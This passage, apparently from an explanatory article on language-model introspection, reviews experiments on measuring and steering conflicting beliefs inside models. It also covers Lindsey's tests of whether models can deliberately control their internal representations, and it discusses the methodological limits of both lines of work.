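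Injected concepts are artificial, whereas an agent choosing whether to look something up needs to monitor its own conflicting beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied conflicting beliefs in Llama-3 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3-4B. They might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. They measured the strength of each answer by translating the model's internal activity into text at many points and counting how often the answer appeared. "New York" was stronger when the prompt attributed the claim to Encyclopaedia Britannica than when it cited an anonymous Reddit post. Boosting one of the competing beliefs steered the final answer 67% to 85% of the time.

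The researchers then showed the models examples labelled with these measurements and asked them to predict the measurement for a new case. The models often did better than chance, but they could have done so partly by reading the prompt, since a claim from an encyclopaedia is likely to have more influence. Artificially boosting a belief also changed the predictions, and nothing in the prompt indicated the boost. This is better evidence of access to an internal state, though the boost might have changed the prediction directly, as with the word "love" in Lindsey's example.

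To test whether models can control their internal states, Lindsey asked them to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their internal activity represented the word more strongly when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, though both instructions raised it above its usual level. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. The result held for every model tested, including the least capable.

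Both instructions contain the word, so reading it can't explain the difference. But the model could respond differently to "think about" and "don't think about" without any information about its own state, just as it responds differently to "write" and "don't write". The instruction also tells the model which change to make. For a stricter test, researchers could follow Liu and colleagues' comparison by setting a task that is easier with a certain idea in mind, without telling the model to think about that idea. They could then measure whether the model brings the idea to mind and does better as a result.
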